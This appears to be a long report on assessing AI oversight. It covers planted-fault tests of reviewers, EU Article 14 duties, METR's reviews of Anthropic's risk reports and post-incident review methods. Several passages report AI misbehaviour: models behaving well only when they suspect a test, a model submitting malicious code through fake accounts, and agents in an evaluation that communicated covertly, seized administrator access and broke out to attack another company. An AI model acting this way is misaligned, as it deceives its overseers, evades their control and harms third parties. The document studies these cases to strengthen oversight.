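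Unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how many real ones the officers would catch. Officers might also learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons. The scores are still useful for comparing officers, since those who do better on planted threats also do better on a separate certification test.

Planting threats also makes officers more willing to report threats, because they come across them more often. This is one of the system's purposes, but it means that a laboratory that planted faults for one week a year would probably overestimate how alert its reviewers were the rest of the year.

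The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has also tested its officers by sending role players through checkpoints with prohibited items. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, reported that an independent contractor's tests suggested TSA's own had overstated the officers' performance. Some airports had also failed to report required test data. ABC News reported in 2015 on other covert tests in which, according to Good Morning America, teams from TSA's parent department got weapons or explosive materials past security 95% of the time.

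That figure shouldn't be compared directly with the 88% at the European airport, because the covert teams tested whole checkpoints, including equipment and procedures, whereas projected images mainly test the person at the screen. TSA explains in *News & Happenings* that its covert tests look for weaknesses in the system and do not test how good the officers are. AI oversight needs both kinds of test, because even an attentive reviewer can't stop an agent's actions if the system never shows them to the reviewer.

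A laboratory could test reviewers by planting harmful actions among an agent's real ones. A planted action might be a request to delete backups, and the software would block the deletion if the reviewer approved it. If one reviewer caught 80 of 100 planted actions and another caught 30, the 95% confidence intervals for their catch rates would be 71% to 87% and 21% to 40%, so the laboratory could be confident that the rates differed. It could test automated monitors the same way, and outsiders could run some of the tests, much as METR and Redwood Research looked for ways around OpenAI's monitoring.

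The planted actions should resemble real incidents closely enough that reviewers can't recognise them by their wording or timing. Even then, they only test for faults that someone has thought of, and a reviewer who catches all of them may still miss a new kind of attack. The planted actions also have to be clearly wrong, or nobody could score the answers, so they measure vigilance better than judgement in borderline cases.

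### Finding out why overseers miss things

The work of Sterz and colleagues can help explain a low hit rate. They describe what strengthens or weakens each of their four conditions for effective oversight: power over the system, knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Training that exposes people to system errors helps them recognise such errors later. Time pressure can deprive reviewers of knowledge, and even of power if they have only a moment to override an output. Someone who both uses a system and oversees it may have conflicting aims, as when a recruiter who must fill a post quickly is also supposed to check the shortlist for unfairness.

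When a reliable system goes a long time without problems, its overseers may gradually stop checking it, which psychologists call "learned carelessness". These overseers are judging their own work by its results. Reviewers may also let doubtful outputs pass if they have to write a report when they override the system but not when they accept its output.

Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervention. An assessor could measure each one separately. The table gives example measures for a laboratory that runs AI agents.

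| Precondition | Question | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Does the reviewer have the right information in time? | Share of agent actions that reach the reviewer's screen, and the delay |
| Information detection | Does the reviewer notice the warning signs? | Hit and false alarm rates on planted faults |
| Information interpretation | Does the reviewer understand what they mean? | Share of planted faults whose severity the reviewer judges correctly |
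| Oversight capability | Does the reviewer have the authority, skill and willingness to act? | Unannounced drills, including at night |
| Intervention feasibility | Is there an action that would work in this situation? | Time from the decision to halt until the agent stops |

Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting who oversees what, which they tried on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave the work to the other. An assessor who only counted overseers would have missed this risk and rated the arrangement well.

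### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns several of these conditions into legal duties for high-risk systems, such as some systems used in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. It would probably not cover most of the coding agents that a laboratory uses internally. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, so the duties do not yet apply.

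Under Article 14, the provider (the company that supplies the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseers to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs
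- interpret its outputs correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it and bring it to a safe halt.

For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing, migration and border uses. A separate provision, Article 26, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

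These are requirements for structure and process. Under Article 14, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, which suggests that an accident alone would not prove a breach. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that providers can't comply merely by warning overseers about automation bias. Because Article 14 requires effective oversight, providers should also check whether the warning works.

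Under signal detection theory, a check on whether a warning improves oversight needs to measure both the hit rate (the share of wrong outputs that overseers override) and the false alarm rate (the share of correct outputs that they override). A warning may make overseers override more outputs without making them any better at recognising the wrong ones. Both rates would then rise, and a provider who measured only the hit rate would count the warning as a success, even though rejecting correct outputs could harm job applicants or patients.

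*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test whether a company meets Article 14. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseers have been trained and that there is a stop button, or researchers could watch overseers work for a set period and record whether they detect faulty outputs and override them correctly. The checklist is cheap, but an auditor who uses it may miss ineffective oversight. The experiment measures effectiveness, but it needs specialists, its results may not apply to other settings, and it may need repeating after the system or staff change. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer.

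They also warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. The usual danger after an accident is the opposite, that critics can always name a check the company should have made. Agreeing on the standard beforehand limits both dangers.

### Rituals and gaming

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing tends to become a ritual. Auditors can't inspect everything an organisation does, so they inspect its systems of control, and the organisation learns to produce the records they want. The records reassure outsiders but may have little to do with the work.

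EDPS (2025) warns that adding a human to an automated decision doesn't by itself ensure better outcomes, and that organisations shouldn't use the human to deflect accountability. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers whose role exists mainly on paper create an illusion of control and may become scapegoats when something fails.

Power's objection is strongest against measures that can hardly produce a bad result. An auditor who asks every year whether there is a stop button will always be told yes, but may discover by pressing it without notice on a busy afternoon that a third of the jobs keep running. Planted faults are useful for the same reason, because a reviewer who approves a planted request to delete the backups fails the test however tidy the records are. These tests can still become a ritual if the laboratory plants only easy faults. The TSA's inflated results are a reason to have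 outsiders run some of the tests, even if nobody suspects the laboratory of cheating.

Reviewers can also game the measure. Those judged only on the share of faults they catch can flag everything, while those judged only on the share of their flags that are correct can report only the most obvious cases. Counting both misses and false alarms, weighted by how serious each is, stops both strategies from working. Reviewers can still concentrate on the kinds of fault the laboratory tends to plant, so the laboratory has to keep changing them. It may also learn more if it uses the scores mainly for training, because large bonuses would give reviewers a reason to share tips about which actions are fake.

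### No agreed right answer

Calculating a hit rate requires knowing which actions were harmful. That is easy for a deleted backup, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* gives a hiring example where it is harder. A provider states that its system is fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's own test, though selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The employer may still look at the applications and reasonably conclude that the selection was fair.

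The provider's figure doesn't bind the overseer either, because discrimination law depends more on context and judges' intuition than on a fixed statistical threshold. If the overseer lets the selection stand, an assessor has to choose a definition of fairness before judging whether this was a miss. Langer, Baum and Schlicker accept that anyone who applies signal detection theory to unfairness has to make that choice.

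An assessor can still measure part of the overseers' work. The assessor can plant cases whose answers everyone accepts, such as an applicant whom the system rejected because it misread a date. For contested cases, the organisation can choose a standard in advance and also report results under others. It can also check whether overseers treat similar applicants alike, and whether they spent long enough on a file to have read it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* suggests having experts examine time stamps for signs of inattention, although a single decision will rarely prove bias. These measures do not show that the overseer's view of fairness is correct, and a report on the oversight should not imply that they do.

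### Whether good process prevents harm

Even an accurate process measure may be only weakly related to safety. Rachel Werner and Eric Bradlow (2006) compared more than 3,600 American hospitals on routine steps in treatment, such as giving aspirin to heart-attack patients. Hospitals at the 75th percentile had slightly lower death rates than those at the 25th. For heart attacks, the difference was about half a percentage point for deaths in hospital and 1.2 points for deaths within a year. For heart failure and pneumonia, the differences were generally smaller.

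This doesn't mean that aspirin is useless, because the measures covered a few steps in complicated treatment, and a hospital can do those well while doing others badly. The lesson for AI oversight is to prefer measures close to the harm. If the harm is a data leak, the share of planted leaks that reviewers stop is a much closer measure than the number of reviewers who have completed a course. But hospitals had clinical trials showing that the recommended steps worked, and most AI oversight procedures have no comparable evidence behind them.

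Laboratories therefore need data on outcomes to learn which process measures are worth using, but serious harms are too rare to provide enough soon. Suppose again that serious harm gets through in 2% of years under sound oversight and 10% under weak oversight. Researchers would need about 140 laboratory-years of records from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If they counted near misses instead, and these occurred in 20% and 60% of years, they would need only about 23 laboratory-years from each group. About ten laboratories could supply those records within five years if they noticed their near misses and reported them honestly.

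## Outside reviews of developers' safety arguments

A developer that wants to release a model this month can't wait for years of near-miss records, so it has to argue from what it already knows about the model and its own precautions. Some developers publish these arguments in risk reports, where they state how much danger their models pose and why, and outside reviewers check the reasoning. A good reviewer can find a weak argument before anyone is hurt. But a poor argument can still reach a correct conclusion, just as poor oversight can still be followed by a good outcome, so reviewers can't judge the argument by its conclusion alone.

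### How a risk report is built

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the central argument of Anthropic's initial pilot report, which was that two Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. By August 2026, Anthropic's report had grown to 186 pages and covered four kinds of danger, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is. One of the four is misalignment in high-stakes settings, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend where it could do great damage. Anthropic raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low".

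Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the misalignment rating with eight claims. Six of them fall into three groups.

| What the claims rest on | What Anthropic claims |
|---|---|
| What the models cannot do | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing). |
| How the models are inclined to behave | Known misalignment would do little harm on average. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, but that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. Severe hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts would do little harm on average. |
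| What the safeguards would stop | Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is known or appears only in certain contexts. They are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does. |

The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong and that there is little risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model.

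Any one of the three groups alone could keep the risk low. A model that can't cause a catastrophe poses little danger whatever its aims, and a capable model is safe if it has no harmful aims. Good enough safeguards would stop a model that had both the ability and harmful aims. A reader needs to know which group mainly keeps the risk low, because the models' limits will not last.

The alignment claims are the hardest to establish. Anthropic offers four arguments that hidden, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. They draw on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, the training these models received, and its assessment of how they behave. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent. If the odds of hidden misalignment start at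 1 to 1 and each argument divides them by three, four independent arguments lower the probability to about 1%. If all four depend on the same observation, that the models behave well when people are watching, they count as one argument and the probability falls only to 25%.

Anthropic concedes several limitations, including that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company concedes objections without changing its conclusions. That can be legitimate if the rating already allows for the objections. Anthropic's report would be more useful if the company explained how far each limitation could move the rating, so that readers could judge whether it does.

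Writing the report also exposed oversight failures. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automated filters against misuse) for chemical and biological weapons, and raised its rating of that risk.

### The May review: a correct conclusion with poor support

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review, and METR also used confidential information from an earlier one.

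Much of the criticism concerned a survey about how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse and badly framed questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no" when summarising the results. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that models will greatly speed up AI research before they can do all of it.

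METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

The absence of such reports is an outcome, and METR was right to use it. If people all over the world have used a model for months and nobody has reported that it can do a researcher's whole job, it probably can't. But this evidence about the model can't show that Anthropic argued well in February, when nobody had the evidence yet.

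A reviewer can judge the argument separately from its conclusion by asking what the same method would have found if the model had been more dangerous. A small survey with coarse answers might have been just as reassuring about a model that was close to automating research. If so, the survey was poor evidence even though the conclusion was right, and Anthropic could make a serious mistake by using the same method on the next model. METR recommended a larger sample, finer-grained answers and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

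### The October review: low risk because of limited capabilities

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were more critical of the August report's misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk as of July was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but the reviewers attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

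A developer and a reviewer can agree about the risk today but disagree greatly about the future, as in this example with invented figures. Each probability applies only if the condition in the row above it is met.

| | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model could cause a catastrophe | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that it would try | 2% | 50% |
| Chance that the safeguards would fail | 10% | 50% |
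| Overall risk | 0.002% | 0.25% |
| Overall risk if the chance in the top row rises to 60% | 0.12% | 15% |

The reviewer chose the 50% figures because the report gives too little reason to go lower, not because the reviewer found a misaligned model or a broken safeguard. Both parties can call the present risk low because the protection in the top row keeps it low under either set of estimates. Once a more capable model removes that protection, the developer still estimates a small risk, while the reviewer estimates one that no regulator should accept, even though the safeguards and the evidence for alignment haven't changed. The weaker model's clean record can't show which of them is right.

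Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers in that position can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but they can't check the evidence against the company's systems. Anthropic's actual oversight could therefore be better or worse than its report showed. The reviewers saw some evidence that it was worse, since examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

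Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, without altering any conclusions. The publication of such a critical review is some evidence that Anthropic was not using the veto to suppress criticism. But when a company has a veto, readers never learn about the reviews it blocks, so they can't tell how representative the published ones are.

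### The November review: a missed early warning

In November METR reviewed what the August report said about automated research, this time with far more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

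These findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger is high. If the models had crossed the threshold and Anthropic had not recognised it, its oversight had failed in an important respect, even though nothing bad had happened and the risk was still low.

The evidence for acceleration came from a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main result, as summarised by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its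 threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

METR had complained in May that Anthropic's argument left out this possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. That criticism was as good in May as it was in November, and it would have been just as good if progress had slowed down.

Greater access meant that METR saw important evidence it could not publish. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from these reviews, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

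In October, METR had seen relatively little but could publish everything it wrote. In November, it had seen internal forecasts, training data and scores for unreleased models, and had interviewed staff, but the public could not examine most of the evidence that had persuaded it. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Other experts might interpret the same evidence differently, but outsiders cannot check whether they would. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

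The reviews also arrived late. METR published the October and November reviews 97 and 113 days after 15 July, respectively. By then, Anthropic had issued the safety documentation for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

### OpenAI's safety cases

*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) announced that OpenAI had introduced safety cases for training runs, which it had proposed in September. These should bring the safety argument earlier in a model's development. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. The change followed a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access.

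A safety case has to support a particular use, so an argument that is adequate at one stage may not be at the next. If a research model runs on an isolated computer, the case for continuing might rest on evidence that the model can't leave that computer. Once employees start using the model on the company's own code, that evidence is little help in judging whether the model could insert a hidden flaw. The company would need evidence about the model's behaviour, or about the reviewers and monitors that check its changes.

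A safety case written before a model moves to the next stage can't use a lucky run of good months in that stage as evidence. But the people writing it have little experience of the model in its new role.

The requirement will only be as strong as the reviews. If the reviewers answer to the people who want to release the model, a weak safety case may pass under commercial pressure. A useful sign of the reviews' strength would be how often reviewers send a case back or block a model's release because of one. That number could be low for a good reason, such as careful preparation, so an auditor would also have to read some of the cases.

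Outsiders can also test some of the claims directly. For example, METR's October 2026 test of OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps. It is much easier to check whether a monitor catches a forbidden action than whether a model has hidden aims.

### Who reviews the developer

The quality of an outside review depends on who the reviewer is as well as what access they have. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "employee-like" access and compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR, which Amodei had named as an example, could not play that role.

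Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is too close to the people it would be checking. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from evaluating Anthropic if it had to be as independent as a financial auditor. The financial ties are less direct. METR takes no cash from laboratories for its services, but it accepts free use of their models for research. It has also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

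METR is also very small, with about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its regulator, Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it liked. Gyges thinks this gives METR a reason not to offend the company.

Anthropic changed its terms a month later. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.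 METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The new terms deal with the veto, the worst feature of the October review, but do less about Gyges's other objections. Six people can't watch a company of that size. They can choose which claims to test, though, and a company that doesn't know which ones they will choose has a reason to support all of them. Access still depends on Anthropic's consent. The redaction terms METR reported for its November reviews were also much broader than the categories in the announcement, covering any non-public information.

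METR's verdicts alone don't establish whether it is independent. In May, October and November it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, as a captured reviewer would have done, but an independent reviewer would also have agreed if the risk really was low. METR's comments on the arguments are more informative, because a reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic had little reason to call the company's report far from adequate. Those comments make outright capture less likely, but friendly reviewers may still criticise the reasoning freely and hesitate to challenge the conclusion. Giving the same evidence to a second team with no ties to Anthropic would be a better test.

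Anthropic has begun to work with other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second team can't repeat a test, nobody will know whether the first team's result was due to the model or to the way that team ran the test.

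### No settled standard of adequacy

A reviewer can point out that a survey was too small without a theory of what an adequate risk report would contain, but it is harder to judge when a developer has done enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field is not ready for conventional auditing because it has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that training has taught a model to do well on those tests. Companies' claims are also too vague to verify or disprove. For example, two reviewers could both accept Anthropic's description of a risk as "low" while their estimates of its probability differ a hundredfold.

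Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than check off a developer's claims. The investigators would form their own hypotheses about the risk, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists who don't stand to gain from faster development could help set standards. Publishing the evidence would also let others judge the investigators' work, so a company would gain less from hiring a friendly investigator.

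METR had already tried something close to this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which it carried out its own pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Investigators in such an assessment can cover any question they consider important, including ones that a developer would have left out of its own argument. They can also ask the same questions about several companies, which is a first step towards a common standard.

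Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. METR's November assessment, published six weeks after her essay, shows how much redactions can remove. But publishing details of how to speed up AI research could itself increase the risk, which is a good reason to keep some of the evidence private. One compromise would be to let a few outside experts, whom the developer did not choose, read everything and say publicly whether they agree with METR's interpretation.

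In the meantime, a reviewer and a developer could agree on a standard for each report before the developer collects the evidence. For example, they might decide how large a survey has to be and which results would make the developer raise its rating.

### Models that suspect a test

Even a well-staffed, independent reviewer with full access depends on tests of the models' behaviour, and a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. This was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In its March review, METR (2026) thought that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's assessment of its alignment. Anthropic's August report lists the same problem among its limitations.

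The problem has since grown. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a misaligned model would misbehave in half of all test scenarios if it never suspected a test, and an aligned model would never misbehave. One clean scenario, meaning one without misbehavior, would then halve the odds that the model is misaligned. Now suppose the misaligned model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in only 2% of scenarios, so halving the odds takes about 34 clean ones. A report that describes hundreds of clean tests may therefore contain much less evidence than it appears to.

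This is close to the worst case. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and one that does believe it may behave no differently. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse, because a model that mistakes a real situation for a test may be less careful. The 96% figure therefore does not show how Mythos 5.2 would behave in ordinary use, though it does make good behaviour in tests harder to interpret.

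Anthropic and AISI have already disagreed about how to interpret test results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that AISI ran in late July, in which Claude Mythos 5 mistook a real developer's software project for a target. The model submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press for its approval, though AISI found no harm. Anthropic and AISI later compared models, and both found that newer ones did this far less. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, but AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation.

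Anyone reviewing the next risk report will have to take a position on which explanation is right, because the improvement supports the alignment claims under the first but hardly does under the second. Developers can reduce their reliance on staged tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining them with monitoring during training and real use, and with auditors who try to make a model misbehave. A model has less reason to suspect a test during real use, but monitoring reveals only what the monitors can detect, so the alignment claims then depend partly on the safeguards.

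Researchers could also compare scenarios in which a model voices suspicion with those in which it does not. If it behaves equally well in both, better training becomes the more likely explanation, unless the model has learned not to voice its suspicions. With Mythos 5.2, though, only about 4% of scenarios would fall in the second group.

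## Post-incident reviews

In a post-incident review, investigators examine an incident or near miss to establish what happened, why, and what should change. They can study what a model did instead of predicting what it might do, but they also know how the events ended, so hindsight bias can affect their judgement of the overseers. Aviation authorities, software companies and safety researchers have developed ways of running reviews that limit this bias.

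Several AI organisations published reviews in 2026. Most describe the agents' behaviour in detail but reveal much less about the decisions of the people in charge.

### Investigation without blame in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the rules for investigating air accidents in Annex 13 to the treaty on civil aviation. Under these rules, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability.

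The country where an aviation accident happens opens the investigation, so the airline cannot decide whether there will be one or who will lead it. Investigators examine the wreckage and flight recorders and interview witnesses. Pilots will say less if they expect a prosecutor to read their statements, so courts can obtain cockpit recordings and witness statements only if a designated authority decides that disclosure is worth the damage it may do to future investigations.

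The investigators then write a report that separates the facts from the analysis, conclusions and recommendations. The factual part covers the organisations involved as well as the crew. Other countries with a stake, such as the one where the manufacturer is based, normally have 60 days to comment on a draft. Authorities that receive a recommendation have 90 days to report what they have done about it or explain why they will not act.

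Courts and employers can still punish people, but only in separate proceedings. Annex 13 also covers serious incidents, in which an accident nearly happened, so two airliners that narrowly miss each other can get the same kind of investigation as two that collide. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that formal reporting systems in aviation and healthcare collect data on near misses as well as accidents, which helps investigators review single cases and find patterns across many.

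### Software post-mortems

Software companies investigate their own failures, usually within days. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes Google's method. Each team decides in advance which events require a written post-mortem. Typical triggers are any loss of data, an outage longer than a set limit, or a fault that a person noticed before the monitoring system detected it. The engineers involved write a timeline and describe the impact, the causes and the repairs, and each repair gets a named owner. Senior engineers review the draft before the team shares it.

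Google calls its post-incident reviews blameless post-mortems. The writers assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. If an engineer typed a command that deleted a database, the writers ask why the system accepted it.

Google's sample post-mortem has a heading for where the team got lucky. An AI laboratory could use the same heading to separate lucky accidents from safeguards that worked. For example, if backups survived only because a technician had unplugged the drive, the team would list that under the heading and would still have to repair the safeguard that should have protected them.

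Blameless post-mortems are good for finding repairs but poor for judging oversight. Their writers assume that everyone acted properly on what they knew, which presupposes that the overseers were careful.

### What people knew, and what a peer would have done

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker developed a way to investigate the overseers' decisions without that assumption. In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, he compares the people in an accident to someone inside a tunnel. The person inside sees only the next few metres, while an investigator outside can see where the tunnel leads and every exit the person passed.

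Investigators using Dekker's method put the events in order and divide them into episodes. For each episode, they establish what information reached people, what else those people had to attend to and what they were trying to achieve. They then explain why each action made sense at the time. They must distinguish information that someone saw from information that was merely somewhere in the system. If a reviewer had 40 alerts at two in the morning, the investigators should look at all 40, in the order they arrived, before deciding that one was an obvious warning.

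Most actions, including many careless ones, make sense to the person who takes them. An engineer who approved two hundred changes without opening them may have had a deadline and seen a long run of harmless changes. Dekker's method can explain why that decision made sense to the engineer, but investigators also need a standard to judge whether it was good enough.

The psychologist James Reason described a substitution test in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), building on work by Neil Johnston. Investigators imagine replacing the person involved with someone of similar training and experience. If the replacement would probably have done the same, given how events looked at the time, blaming the individual has little point, and the investigators should examine the system. Reason also has them ask whether the person meant to do harm, was impaired, knowingly broke a workable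 rule or had a history of similar mistakes.

Investigators can put the question to real peers, who should answer before they learn the outcome.

The peer test fails if a whole profession is careless. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Similarly, an AI reviewer who did what any colleague would have done may not be to blame, but the laboratory's oversight may still have been unsound.

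### Recklessness and just culture

Critics object that no-blame reviews protect reckless people. An engineer who knows that every investigation will end in a software fix has less reason to open the files. Careful colleagues may also wonder why they take care, and people whose data has leaked may reasonably ask why nobody faces any consequences.

Supporters of "just culture" reply that staff can speak openly about mistakes as long as everyone knows which conduct the organisation will not tolerate. A 2014 EU regulation on aviation reporting describes such a culture as one that does not punish people for decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

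David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who promoted just culture in American hospitals, bases the response to an incident on the conduct of the people involved. A tired reviewer who clicks "approve" instead of "reject" has made an error and needs support, and probably a better interface. If reviewers have drifted into skimming long files because everybody does, their manager should coach them and remove the pressure to hurry. Discipline is for people who consciously disregard a serious and unjustifiable risk, such as an engineer who switches off a monitor after learning that an agent has been deleting files.

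Under this scheme, the response depends on what the person did, not on how much damage followed. Someone who switches off the monitor faces discipline even if the agent then does nothing, and the tired reviewer gets support even if the click caused serious damage. A laboratory that followed the scheme consistently would avoid the penalty lottery that Lewis's argument makes hard to defend.

Dekker objects that somebody has to draw the line between risky and reckless conduct, and that person usually knows how much damage followed. Skimming a file may look like a bad habit after a quiet week and like recklessness after a leak. Managers also have an interest in drawing the line where it exposes their staff to blame and not themselves. A laboratory can reduce both problems by deciding before any incident who will draw the line, keeping that person out of the investigation, and having them also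 judge some cases in which nothing went wrong.

Just culture therefore does not prevent investigators from saying that oversight was unsound. They can grade the decisions and leave discipline to someone else.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with enough dates to begin the kind of reconstruction Dekker recommends. The table stops before the break-in so readers can consider the decisions first.

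| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. | Training continued. |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation that were communicating through a message board. | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. |
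| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. | They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI added restrictions over two days. |
| 7 July | Leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed. |

OpenAI could apply the peer test to the advice of 27 June by giving 20 experienced responders from other companies the alert file, mixed in with alerts that led to no incident. If 16 of them would have stopped the evaluation, the advice was probably below a reasonable standard. If only four would have, investigators should look instead at the instructions and training that responders receive.

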